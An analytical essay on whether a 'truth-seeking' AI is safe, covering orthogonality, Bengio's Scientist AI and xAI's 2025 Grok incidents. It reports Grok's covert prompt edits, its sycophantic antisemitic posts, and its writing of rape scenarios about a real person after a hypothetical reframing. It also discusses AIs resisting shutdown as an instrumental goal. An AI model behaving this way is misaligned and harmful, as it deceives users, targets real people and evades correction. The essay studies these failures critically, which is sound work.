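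An AI also can't always avoid morality by giving conditional answers. Such answers may be enough when someone asks a chatbot about eating meat, but an AI that manages a farm has to either send the pigs to slaughter or not. That decision will depend on someone's values, and telling the AI to be curious is also a choice of values. As Alexander put it, Musk would still be deciding the AI's goal, but indirectly and without being able to reverse his decision.

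### Could a truth-seeker discover morality?

A more hopeful possibility, which Musk has not relied on, is that "it is wrong to kill people" is a truth like any other, and that an AI good enough at finding truths will find it and behave accordingly.

The main obstacle is the **orthogonality thesis**. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defines this as the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. An AI could be brilliant at all of these even if its only final goal were to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

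This rests on an old distinction between facts and values. David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, held that a belief cannot move anyone to act without some desire. An AI that knows precisely how much a poison hurts could use that knowledge to cause pain or to prevent it, depending on its goals.

Nor would an intelligent agent be quick to change what it wants. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines an AI that makes paperclips and wonders whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It has to judge the question by some standard, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. By that standard, switching is nearly always a mistake. (He allows for odd exceptions. A stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first one changes its goal, and promise a mountain of paperclips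 if it does.)

Orthogonality allows for an AI with the goal Musk proposes, understanding the universe, because it holds that almost any final goal is possible. But Bostrom also argued that most final goals give an agent the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and keeping its goals intact. A curious AI can't learn anything more if people switch it off. Chimpanzees can't switch humans off or build a rival species, so Musk's comparison leaves out the main reason an AI might have to act against the people it finds interesting.

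Several writers reject this picture. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses paperclip scenarios as highly unrealistic, on the grounds that intelligence and values are not fully separate. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt them whatever its designers want. Some everyday evidence also links intellect with decency. Dung defends orthogonality in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* but mentions that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg a striking exception.

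For this reply to save humanity, four things have to be true. Häggström calls the first three together the "Moral Realism Tall Order":

1. Objective moral truths exist (moral realism).
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
3. An agent that knows them must act on them (internalism).
4. What they require is good for humans.

A truth-seeking AI has an unusually good chance of discovering moral truths because it would look for them. It might even do better than people. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that people may prefer not to learn moral truths if knowing them would force them to act. An AI that wanted to know every truth would still want to learn these.

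I think the reply is weakest on the third point. An AI could know that killing is wrong the way it knows the boiling point of lead, without being motivated to act on it. Bostrom adds that even if full moral understanding does compel action, a system might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty such understanding requires.

The fourth could go badly if the true morality is that the universe should contain as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so an AI that obeyed this morality would turn them, and everything else, into "hedonium", matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible per kilogram. Bostrom has suggested sparing the Milky Way for humans as a compromise.

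None of this proves the realists wrong, and philosophers still disagree about the first three. But Musk would need several contested propositions to be true at once. Even if they were, people would be safe because the AI was moral, not because it was curious.

### A predictor with no goals

The best-developed case for getting safety from truthfulness comes from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He calls his proposal **Scientist AI** and works on it at LawZero, a nonprofit that began in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025).

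In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI could escape human control only if it had intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goals. They propose to keep the intelligence, limit the actions to answering questions, and leave out the goals. Their AI would have a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to calculate how probable an answer is. If two theories explain the data equally well but only one predicts that a drug is deadly, the inference machine averages over both instead of relying on one.

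Unlike a chatbot, the AI trains on ordinary text that has been converted into records of who claimed what. "The Earth is flat" becomes "this person wrote that the Earth is flat", which is true even though the Earth is round. Only things like measurements and proofs go in as plain facts. The AI then has to find the best explanation for all the records. Bengio told the podcast 80,000 Hours that a thousand flat-Earthers would not necessarily convince such a system, because a shared false belief explains their posts better than a flat Earth does. This addresses Musk's worry that models learn popular errors from the internet.

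*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the proposal into a mathematical argument. Its central condition is that the predictor must be "disinterested", meaning that training never rewards it for what its answers cause in the world. Such a predictor can forecast that its answer will start a panic, but training has given it no incentive to cause or prevent one. The paper calls a predictor "honest" if its answers depend only on its data and starting assumptions, and not on what the answers might cause, so an honest predictor can still be wrong.

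They then bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the data equally well, and *C* is how much training could inflate that share. For illustration, if one in a million were dangerous and training made them at most a hundred times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in ten thousand. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many false answers that all fit together, and *C* to be small because nothing in training rewards such a pattern.

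Suppose a curious agent and Bengio's predictor are both asked whether people go mad after ten years alone. The curious agent gains by finding out, so it has a reason to lock somebody up. The predictor estimates a probability, say 80%, and stops. Bengio expects the predictor to be safe because it has no goal, whereas Musk hopes an AI will be safe if its goal is to seek the truth.

Musk and Bengio also differ on how to train an AI. Musk expects future AIs to learn by trying things in reality, such as testing a rocket design and seeing whether it explodes. Bengio's condition rules out rewarding the predictor for outcomes that its own answers caused, although someone could record the explosion as data for a later round of training.

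Bengio's proposal has large gaps of its own. The 2026 paper specifies what the conversion of text has to achieve but gives no finished method for doing it. The safety result does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the predictor. Building such an agent would not be hard, since a program could repeatedly query the predictor for what an agent would do next to reach some goal, and then do it. Bengio himself now wants to build an agent from the predictor, with similar guarantees, because customers want agents. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast, reports that critics doubt the guarantees would be so solid in practice and fear the system will arrive too late to matter.

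The proposal by Bengio and colleagues is still the closest thing to a worked-out version of "truthful, therefore safe", but it does not apply to Grok, which xAI trains with reinforcement learning and sells as an agent. Bengio and colleagues also say that their system is not guaranteed to arrive at moral truth.

### How to read a failure

Musk claims that if an AI seeks the truth above all, it will be safe. If Grok urged a user to attack his neighbor, we could interpret this in three ways.

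One possible explanation is that the claim is false and Grok did harm while seeking the truth. To show that this happened, a researcher would need evidence that Grok's statements matched what it internally represented as true, that its beliefs followed the evidence, and that its truth-seeking caused the harm, rather than some other instruction. Correctly telling a stalker where his victim lives could be such a case. Since Musk speaks of probabilities, one such case would weaken his claim without refuting it.

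If Grok is not truth-seeking, its behavior doesn't refute the claim that a maximally truth-seeking AI will be safe, but xAI is wrong to describe Grok as truth-seeking. Signs that Grok is not truth-seeking would be prompts or rewards that favor something other than truth, errors that mostly lean toward one person's opinions, or answers that change to suit whoever is asking.

**Nobody yet knows how to train an AI to seek truth.** xAI made a serious attempt, but the training produced something else. Bengio and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. In goal misspecification, developers reward the wrong thing because they can't define the right one precisely. In goal misgeneralization, they reward the right thing, but the AI learns a different goal that leads to the same behavior in training. A model that passed good tests of honesty in training and then failed in new situations would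 be strong evidence for this explanation, especially if other companies that tried the same thing got the same result. Musk's claim might then still be true, but it would be no use as a safety plan until somebody worked out how to train an AI to seek truth.

If Grok behaves unsafely, either xAI's claim is false or Grok is not maximally truth-seeking, and people may choose between these readings based on their opinion of Musk. His supporters can easily defend the claim, because "if truth-seeking, then safe" and "not safe" together imply "not truth-seeking". But if they explain every failure this way, the claim predicts nothing. To avoid this, researchers have to measure whether Grok seeks the truth separately from whether it behaves well, and preferably beforehand.

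Good behavior from Grok is also ambiguous evidence, because a filter may have blocked the harmful answer, or Grok may be too weak to do the kind of damage Musk's claim is about.

The most useful simple experiment is to change one part of the system at a time. If the bad answers stop when xAI deletes a line from the system prompt, that line was at least part of the cause, and anyone who can read it can judge whether it was an instruction to seek the truth. If the bad answers continue under many different prompts, the cause is more likely in the weights. In that case, outsiders would need the training data and scoring rules, which xAI keeps secret, to find out whether the company tried to train truth-seeking and failed or rewarded something else all along.

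## The February and May 2025 prompt changes

Twice in the first half of 2025, someone at xAI edited Grok's instructions, and Grok's answers changed. Both times, the answers returned to normal after the company removed the edit. These incidents come close to an experiment that changes one layer and leaves the rest alone, but nobody designed them that way, and xAI has disclosed only part of what happened each time.

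### A line about Musk and Trump

Soon after Grok 3 came out in February 2025, users asked it, "Who is the biggest misinformation spreader?" Some had turned on its "Think" setting, which shows the **chain of thought**, the working text a model writes before its final answer. TechCrunch (2025) reproduced the behavior once and reported that this text mentioned an explicit instruction not to name Donald Trump or Elon Musk. By the morning of February 23, Grok was naming Trump again.

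An X user known as Wyatt Walls found the instruction. VentureBeat described screenshots from Walls that showed an instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". In a post that the Latin Times reproduced, Walls wrote that the line was in the part of the prompt that returns search results.

So the line removed evidence without requiring Grok to state anything false. Suppose a search for the worst spreaders of misinformation returns ten articles, of which six name Musk, one names Trump and three name an obscure website. A model that follows the line is left with only the three that name the website. It can summarize and cite them all accurately and still give the wrong answer, and a reader who checked the citations would find no errors.

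Igor Babuschkin, the xAI co-founder who led its engineering, confirmed the instruction that same Sunday. According to Fortune (2025), he said an employee had made the change thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". The employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Babuschkin said xAI reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that "Elon was not involved at any point". He also argued that xAI deliberately leaves its prompts unprotected so users can see what it asks of Grok. This argument has merit, because a company that hid its prompts could have kept such a line for much longer.

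Babuschkin did not name the employee, and it is unclear how many answers the line affected or what it was meant to help with. His statement that Musk was not involved may well be true, but an employee can act without orders and still be guessing what the owner would like.

Walls also briefly got Grok past the instruction, and it swore at both men and accused them of posting wild things to enormous audiences. The reply is mostly evidence that a user can coax Grok into swearing at its owner, though some people praised its blunt honesty.

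### "White genocide" in answers about baseball

By that spring, many people on X were tagging @grok to settle their arguments, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. On May 14, a baseball podcast asked it for the statistics of Baltimore Orioles shortstop Gunnar Henderson. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), Grok answered and then added a monologue about attacks on white farmers in South Africa.

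The same subject turned up in replies about cats, about HBO Max's new name and about proposed cuts to Medicaid, the American health program for people on low incomes. One user wanted to confirm the salary of Max Scherzer, a pitcher for the Toronto Blue Jays. Grok's reply included this:

> The claim of 'white genocide' in South Africa is highly debated.

Grok then cited AfriForum, a group that campaigns for Afrikaners, and the song "Kill the Boer", which dates from the struggle against apartheid.

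In *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*, Wiggers (2025) traced the strange replies to the @grok account and put the number of affected posts in the dozens. The replies stopped after a few hours, and many were deleted.

Some of Grok's replies gave a reason, stating that its creators had instructed it to accept the genocide as real and racially motivated, and that this conflicted with its design to give evidence-based answers. Grok also gave the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the text of the instruction. That text required it to accept the "white genocide" narrative and reflect it in its responses "even if the query is unrelated".

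Platformer cautioned against trusting this, because a chatbot can invent a description of its own prompt. Still, the alleged text fits what users saw quite well. It would explain why the topic appeared under posts about baseball, which an instruction limited to South African politics would not. The Scherzer reply fits less well, because it called the claim "highly debated", and a model that fully obeyed an order to accept the claim as real would have gone further.

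### The evidence on South African farm murders

The 1948 UN convention defines genocide as killing and certain other acts committed with the intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. South African police recorded 26,232 murders in 2024 and linked 44 of them, about one in 600, to farming communities. Eight of the 44 victims were farmers.

Some attacks on South African farms are extremely brutal. Whether farmers face a higher risk than other South Africans is unclear, because people disagree about how many farmers there are. But robbery and murder are common in South Africa, so even a high risk to farmers is not evidence of a plan to destroy white people. In February 2025, a South African judge in a dispute over an inheritance meant for a white supremacist group called the idea of such a plan "clearly imagined" and "not real".

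Grok had reached much the same conclusion before the edit, rejecting Musk's version of the claim when users asked it to check. Musk grew up in South Africa and often posts that white people there suffer disproportionate violence and discrimination. The subject was in the news because the Trump administration had granted refugee status to dozens of white South Africans the week of the incident.

Calling the claim "highly debated" was therefore misleading. People do debate it, but the phrase presented a claim with very little evidence behind it as an open question. This was a substantial change for people who used @grok to settle arguments, and no new evidence justified it.

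### "An unauthorized modification"

xAI left reporters' questions unanswered for more than a day. Late on Thursday, May 15, it posted an explanation on X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, it wrote, "an unauthorized modification was made to the Grok response bot's prompt on X". The change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", which violated the company's "internal policies and core values". xAI said it had conducted a thorough investigation. It added that somebody had circumvented its process for reviewing code changes.

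This explanation of the mechanism is convincing. The behavior started suddenly, ended within hours and came from one account on one platform, which fits a change to @grok's prompt much better than retraining of the model. Two computer scientists who spoke to 404 Media had already suspected the prompt, because editing it is how someone would change a chatbot's output very quickly and without regard for side effects.

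Platformer compared the incident with "Golden Gate Claude," a 2024 version of Anthropic's model Claude that was given an obsession by a more laborious method. Anthropic located the features inside Claude that represented the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified them. When someone asked the model how to spend $10, it recommended driving over the bridge and paying the toll. Its answers looked much like Grok's, so the main evidence that Grok's behavior came from the prompt is the timing on May 14.

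xAI's statement gives almost no account of who was responsible, and its key sentence doesn't mention a person. Gizmodo wrote that the answers "just leave us with more questions", and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not say what had happened to the personnel involved. xAI also did not quote the instruction or explain how anyone had got around the review.

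The motive is equally unclear. The edit favored a view that Musk holds, which made him an obvious suspect. But an employee could also have made it to please him, or to embarrass him, which it did because the instruction was so clumsy.

Even the "core values" are hard to check. More than a year after the incident, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a nonprofit's safety grading of AI companies, still listed no detailed public specification from xAI of how its models should behave, though Anthropic and OpenAI both publish one.

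In February, by Babuschkin's account, an employee changed the live prompt without asking anyone. Somebody did the same in May, less than three months later, so if xAI had tightened its review in between, the tighter review was not enough to prevent it.

### The reply about six million

On May 15, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok replied that historical records, "often cited by mainstream sources", put the number at around six million. It then said it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence", because people could manipulate numbers to suit a political story (PolitiFact, 2025). Grok also called the scale of the tragedy undeniable and condemned the genocide.

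Condemning the Holocaust does not excuse Grok's skepticism about the death toll. *Grok says it's 'skeptical' about Holocaust death toll, then blames 'programming error'* points out that the US State Department's definition of Holocaust denial includes grossly minimizing the number of victims in contradiction to reliable sources. Primary evidence is abundant. In a January 1943 telegram intercepted by British codebreakers, an SS officer reported that 1,274,166 people had arrived at four sites of the killing program in occupied Poland by the end of 1942. Historians combine such documents with deportation lists and with censuses from before and after the war.

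By Friday, Grok's replies attributed its original answer to the May 14 change. One reply, quoted by The Guardian, said xAI had corrected the problem by May 15, "stating it was a rogue employee's action", but xAI's statement had not mentioned a rogue employee. The reply also referred to academic debate over the exact figures. Historians do differ on these, and Raul Hilberg's well-known estimate is 5.1 million, but they do not share the doubt Grok had expressed. In another reply, quoted by Futurism, Grok described its original answer as "nuanced, not skeptical", although that answer had used the word "skeptical".

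The programming error explanation reported in many headlines came from Grok's output, though readers could easily mistake it for a statement from xAI. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the Holocaust reply was connected to the edit.

There are at least two plausible explanations for the Holocaust reply. The first is that the edit caused it. The Decoder suggested that a model instructed to accept one narrative that mainstream sources reject could begin to doubt those sources on other subjects. The timing is a problem for this explanation. The "white genocide" replies had stopped on Wednesday and the Holocaust reply came on Thursday, so the instruction must have stayed in place, at least in part, after its most visible effect ended. xAI gave a time for the edit but did not say when it was fixed.

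The other explanation is that Grok's ordinary prompt was enough to produce the answer. The prompts xAI published that week described @grok as "extremely skeptical" and instructed it not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. If that wording was already live on Thursday, Grok's distrust of a figure because "mainstream sources" cite it looks a lot like a model following its normal instructions too far. This would be worse for xAI, because nobody could call those instructions unauthorized. The public record does not show which explanation is right.

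### What became of the remedies

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team that would respond when its automated systems missed a bad answer. Platformer quoted the company's hope that these steps would make people trust Grok more "as a truth-seeking AI".

xAI published the prompts almost at once on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. In a statement that IT-Online reproduced, it said the public could review and comment on "every prompt change that we make to Grok". The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight companies that November and found that only xAI and Anthropic published their system prompts.

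But xAI did not publish every change. It partly blamed Grok's July posts praising Hitler on a line about not being afraid to offend politically correct people, and the software developer Simon Willison could not find that line in the published history. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison (2025) called xAI's manual updates to the repository "clearly not adequate for the job" and recommended automatic updates. He also recorded that xAI shared its later July corrections on GitHub.

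The repository has since fallen out of date. xAI's GitHub page lists the Grok prompts as last updated on November 18, 2025, and three of its other projects as updated on September 10, 2026. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index dates the last prompt update to December 2025, and still credits xAI with releasing prompts regularly. Both dates are more than six months before Grok 4.5, so the public is reading old prompts unless xAI has kept the same ones through several new models.

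Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, went further in April and called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products. The dates fit his claim better than the index's. xAI did release the prompts and code of Grok Build, its coding agent, in July 2026, but the May 2025 incident happened in the chatbot on X, where an up-to-date record of the prompts would help most.

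There is no comparable public record of the added checks or the monitoring team. xAI may have created both, but it has not shown outsiders how the checks work or who does the monitoring. When PolitiFact asked in July 2025 what the company was doing about hate speech, xAI did not respond.

Publishing prompts has a limit, because readers cannot confirm that Grok is running the text on GitHub, and someone who made an unauthorized change would be unlikely to publish it there. Users caught both edits from Grok's own output, which is a good reason to let the model disclose its prompt on request, as Babuschkin said xAI did.

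### How much of this was Grok?

In both incidents, someone changed Grok's system prompt but not its weights. Neither edit was an instruction to seek the truth, so neither incident is a case of truth-seeking causing harm, and neither refutes Musk's claim that a maximally truth-seeking AI will be safe. The incidents do weaken xAI's description of Grok as truth-seeking, because while each edit was live, whether Grok aimed at the truth depended on whoever could edit its prompt.

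The May edit was also the kind of order Musk had warned against for two years, one that forces an AI to assert a falsehood. If the instruction did cause the Holocaust reply, it would be a small example in his favor, though the first well-known case would have come from his own company.

xAI's supporters have a reasonable defense. An order from outside tells us little about what a model is disposed to do without it, in the same way that a false script tells us little about the newsreader. Grok had rejected Musk's version of the claim before the edit. Under the edit, it hedged, and it told some users that the instruction conflicted with evidence-based answers. In February, its working text had revealed the order to leave out Musk and Trump. A model trained to protect its owner at all costs would presumably have kept quiet.

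This defense is about half right. The incidents are weak and mildly favorable evidence about the beliefs in Grok's weights. But obedience is also a disposition that comes from training. A model that put the truth above its operator's orders could have reported Henderson's statistics and stopped there. Grok didn't warn most of the people who asked about baseball or HBO that anyone had tampered with its answers.

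Repeating an instruction is also weak evidence of honesty. A model can mention its prompt simply because the prompt is in its input, and within two days the same account was attributing to xAI words the company had not used. Outsiders could believe Grok about the edit mainly because xAI then confirmed that there had been one.

Platformer concluded that models "ultimately" express what their creators tell them to, whatever values their training data may contain. The hedged replies suggest that this is slightly too strong, but it is closer to the truth than the idea that Grok is committed to facts in a way no employee can switch off. Because Grok follows its prompt, the problem was also easy to fix, and xAI could get it back to answering questions about baseball within hours. Scott Alexander had preferred AIs that follow orders for this reason. An AI that held to its own aims against its operator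 would have resisted both the sabotage and the repair.

The February edit is probably a better guide than the May edit to what a careful manipulator would do. People noticed the May instruction because it affected Grok's replies to unrelated posts, such as ones about cats. Platformer expected later interventions to become "more subtle, relevant, and personalized". With a little refinement, such as applying only when someone asked about South Africa, the May instruction might have stayed in place for months.

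## The July 2025 posts praising Hitler

The @grok account spent much of July 8, 2025, praising Adolf Hitler and abusing Jews, politicians and ordinary users. Less than two months earlier, xAI had promised to stop employees from changing Grok's prompt without review. In February and May, Grok had stopped misbehaving once xAI removed a single edit. The July episode is harder to explain because xAI changed several things within five days and disclosed only some of them.

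### The weekend before

On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that people would notice a difference in its answers. He did not say what had changed. He had earlier promised to retrain the chatbot and had asked X users for "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true (Ha, 2025, *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’*).

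Grok's answers changed almost at once. On Saturday, according to Fast Company (2025), a user asked Grok about a viral post suggesting that films become impossible to enjoy "once you know". Grok said Hollywood was full of propaganda, including anti-white stereotypes and forced diversity. When another user asked whether a particular group was behind this, Grok pointed to "Jewish executives". The Forward dates that second answer to Sunday. The question was leading, and Grok attributed part of its answer to "critics", but *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”* reports that Grok had previously called claims of Jewish control a myth.

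Grok gave other partisan or strange answers that weekend, several of which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *No, Grok, No*. Grok told one user that electing more Democrats would be harmful, citing the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. It also answered a question about Musk and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk. One user said that Grok's published prompts had not changed.

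xAI changed Grok's instructions on Sunday, July 6, at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. The new lines told Grok to look for sources from all sides, to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated". Fortune (2025) noted that the May prompt had only warned Grok not to defer automatically to the media. Wyatt Walls, the X user who had found February's hidden instruction, noticed that around the same time xAI had also deleted lines telling Grok to be cautious about posts on X and search results.

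### Sixteen hours

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, July 7, xAI updated some of the code that prepares @grok's input. It was 8 a.m. on Tuesday in Warsaw, and Polish users were the first to notice. 80,000 Hours' video reconstruction, *MechaHitler*, contrasts their exchanges with one from the day before, in which Grok gave neutral facts and ignored provocation. After the update, Grok wrote obscene abuse about Prime Minister Donald Tusk, his wife and other politicians. It also attacked Tusk's main opponents. When The Guardian asked about these posts, Grok replied that truth takes priority over politeness. Grok also insulted Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and his late mother.

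An X account named Cindy Steinberg set off the best-known exchange at about 8 a.m. Pacific. A troll ran the account with a stolen photograph and had used it to celebrate the deaths of white children in that month's Texas floods. A user showed Grok a screenshot of a woman and asked who she was. Grok identified her as Steinberg, called her a radical leftist and said of her surname "every damn time", a phrase the far right uses to suggest that Jews are behind whatever has gone wrong. When asked what it meant, Grok said the name was Ashkenazi Jewish and then gave a series of stereotypes about Jews.

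Grok had also misidentified the woman. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced what appears to be the same video to a TikTok post from 2021, four years before the floods. The woman's name tag showed a different name. CBS News reported that Grok posted that it had misidentified her, then kept posting antisemitic comments.

Far-right accounts joined in. Andrew Torba, founder of the social network Gab, shared the exchange approvingly, and when a user replying to him asked Grok which twentieth-century figure could best deal with "this problem", Grok chose Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts then got it to recommend a second Holocaust, and it also called the figure of six million Jewish dead inflated. In a thread that has since disappeared, a user introduced the name "MechaHitler", a robotic Hitler from the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*, and Grok began calling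 itself that, which it later described as satire.

Another group of users asked for violent sexual stories about Will Stancil, a lawyer and policy researcher in Minnesota. Grok refused at first but complied when they presented the request as hypothetical. It described raping him, suggested a way into his home and commented on when he was likely to be asleep. It sometimes added that rape is a serious crime. Stancil said he saw hundreds of posts about himself. These replies probably came closest to enabling physical harm, because they gave hostile strangers a plan for attacking him.

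xAI disabled @grok at 3:13 p.m. Pacific, 16 hours and 13 minutes after the update. For a while the account answered with images only, as Peters, in *Grok stops posting text after flood of antisemitism and Hitler praise*, described, and then those stopped too. By 6:08 p.m., when Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) appeared, xAI had announced that it was deleting posts and had acted to ban hate speech before Grok published it. It added that it was "training only truth-seeking". That evening it took the politically incorrect line out of the published prompt.

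The surviving screenshots do not show how often Grok behaved like this. Mowshowitz readily agreed that people had cherry-picked and partly engineered the examples, and warned that a message to Grok can contain invisible instructions. 80,000 Hours found that Grok praised Hitler when baited and then, when asked to follow up, called him a genocidal monster. Suppose that only 1% of attempts to get a pro-Hitler reply succeeded. The chance of at least one success in 300 attempts would be

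1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

and the one success is what people would share. xAI has never published the real rate. But a low rate would not excuse much, because Grok was answering in public and the people baiting it could try as often as they liked.

### "Maximally based"

Grok's behavior on July 8 depended on two sets of instructions. The July 6 lines were public on GitHub, but almost all of the second set became public only on July 12, when xAI (2025) explained that the update had appended eleven old instructions to Grok's input. One of them began "You are maximally based and truth seeking AI". "Based" is internet slang, popular on the right, for saying what you think without caring who objects.

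xAI looked for which of the eleven lines caused the posts by running what it called ablations, which means removing parts of a system and observing what changes. It blamed three of the lines.

| Instruction, in summary | When outsiders could read it | Did xAI blame it? |
|---|---|---|
| Make politically incorrect claims if well substantiated | July 6 | No |
| Assume subjective views from the media are biased | July 6 | No |
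| Be extremely skeptical; don't blindly defer to mainstream authority or media | May, and again July 12 | No |
| Be "maximally based and truth seeking" | July 12 | No |
| Tell it like it is; don't fear offending politically correct people | July 12 | Yes |
| Reflect the tone, context and language of the post | July 12 | Yes |
| Reply like a human, be engaging, don't repeat what the post already says | July 12 | Yes |

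Some of the remaining instructions were sensible. Grok was supposed to say when it was guessing and give its reasons, but it failed to do this with the woman in the screenshot. Another instruction forbade links and citations, so readers had no quick way to check what Grok told them.

### How the thread replaced the truth

None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler, but a hypothetical case shows how they could still have led to the posts. People on X are angry about a small-town baker. One of them writes that the baker poisons children and that the local newspaper is covering it up, though the newspaper has reported that health inspectors visited and found nothing. Somebody tags Grok and asks, "What's this guy's deal?"

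With ordinary instructions, Grok would probably mention the inspectors. On July 8, its instructions made that less likely. It was supposed to be suspicious of the newspaper, and it no longer had the old warning about posts on X, so it could mistake ten angry strangers for ten witnesses. It had to match the tone of a contemptuous thread. It also had to avoid repeating what people had already written, which made simply agreeing with them awkward. The easiest way to meet all these demands was to add a new accusation in the same sneering tone.

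X then publishes that reply in the thread, where it becomes part of the input for Grok's next reply. Grok now has to match a nastier conversation than before, and again add something to it. xAI described much the same effect, writing that the lines made Grok reinforce leanings that users had already introduced, "including any hate speech in the same X thread".

Grok had the instruction "You are truth seeking" the whole time. But a model can match the tone of a thread using only the text in front of it, while checking a claim, such as that a baker poisons children, takes evidence from elsewhere. The instruction does not supply that evidence or a method for weighing it.

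The line about not fearing to offend has a related fault. It allowed Grok to make offensive claims without giving it any more reason to check whether they were true. The line expresses Musk's view that political correctness makes AI lie. A chatbot that avoids giving offense will be less informative, because some true statements offend people, but many false ones do too.

Two other effects may have made things worse. Mowshowitz suggested that once a model has written something hateful, it predicts what someone who writes such things would write next. 80,000 Hours suggested that Grok's live search of X may have found the most popular posts of the day, which by then were screenshots of Grok praising Hitler. Both explanations are plausible, but xAI has not released the logs needed to confirm them.

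While making these posts, Grok defended itself with phrases such as "truth ain't always comfy" and "reality doesn't care about feelings", NPR reported. It sounded like a fearless truth-teller but got basic facts wrong.

### Three explanations in a week

Musk gave the first explanation on Wednesday, July 9, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". He later called the cause "a system prompt regression", PC Gamer reported. In software, a regression is a fault that appears or returns after a code change. In his first explanation, Musk was describing sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Sycophancy explains well the replies to Torba's followers and the stories about Stancil, which users worked to obtain.

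Early on Saturday, July 12, xAI apologized for "the horrific behavior that many experienced". It attributed the posts to the July 7 update, which it described as a change to code upstream of the bot and "independent of the underlying language model". The update had been live for 16 hours. xAI said it had deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the system, replayed the threads that had triggered the posts, and added new checks before release.

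In May, xAI had blamed an "unauthorized modification" by somebody who got around its review. In July, it wrote that the change "triggered an unintended action" and did not call the change unauthorized. 80,000 Hours attributes the unintended action to an unnamed engineer, but xAI's text does not mention one. By xAI's own account, then, nobody had broken the rules, and its normal process for releasing code had let the instructions through.

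In that respect July was worse than May, because a company has to redesign a faulty process rather than just discipline a rogue employee. xAI said it tests a new model and the prompt against the types of people who use X before connecting the model to @grok. Either those tests did not cover updates to the surrounding code, or they missed the problem. After May, xAI had also promised that a team would monitor Grok around the clock. xAI did not report noticing anything until "the morning of July 8", and the Steinberg exchange began seven hours before xAI disabled the bot.

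xAI's third explanation, on July 15, concerned Grok 4. The company said that the new model had no surname, so when someone asked for one it searched the internet and found "a viral meme where it called itself 'MechaHitler'" (Willison, 2025). xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's own identity. In the same statement, it explained why Grok 4 had been searching for Musk's opinions.

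This explains why the name came back, but not where it came from. Grok 4 could find the meme only because @grok had already been calling itself MechaHitler on July 8. The search worked in a narrow sense, since many people online were calling Grok that. But a system that searches for the truth about itself and finds mostly jokes about its last malfunction needs another source of information about itself.

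### What the dates support

Several facts fit xAI's account of July 8. The abuse began in Poland on the morning the update went live. Mowshowitz wrote on July 9 that by all reports the private version of Grok had stayed normal, and xAI said that no other service was affected. The next morning, The Forward asked Grok again about the best twentieth-century leader, and it recommended Nelson Mandela. At least some of the revived instructions also appear to be old, since the "extremely skeptical" wording was in the prompt that xAI published in May, according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*.

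Some critics, such as Techdirt in *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X*, simply blamed the two lines that xAI had published on July 6, about biased media and politically incorrect claims. Those lines may well have contributed, but they had been public for about 31 hours before the update, and the worst posts came after it. xAI evidently did not think the permission to make politically incorrect claims was the main problem either, because it soon restored that permission. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* found it in the prompt published after the apology, now limited to claims with "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* noted that it was there again after the changes of July 15.

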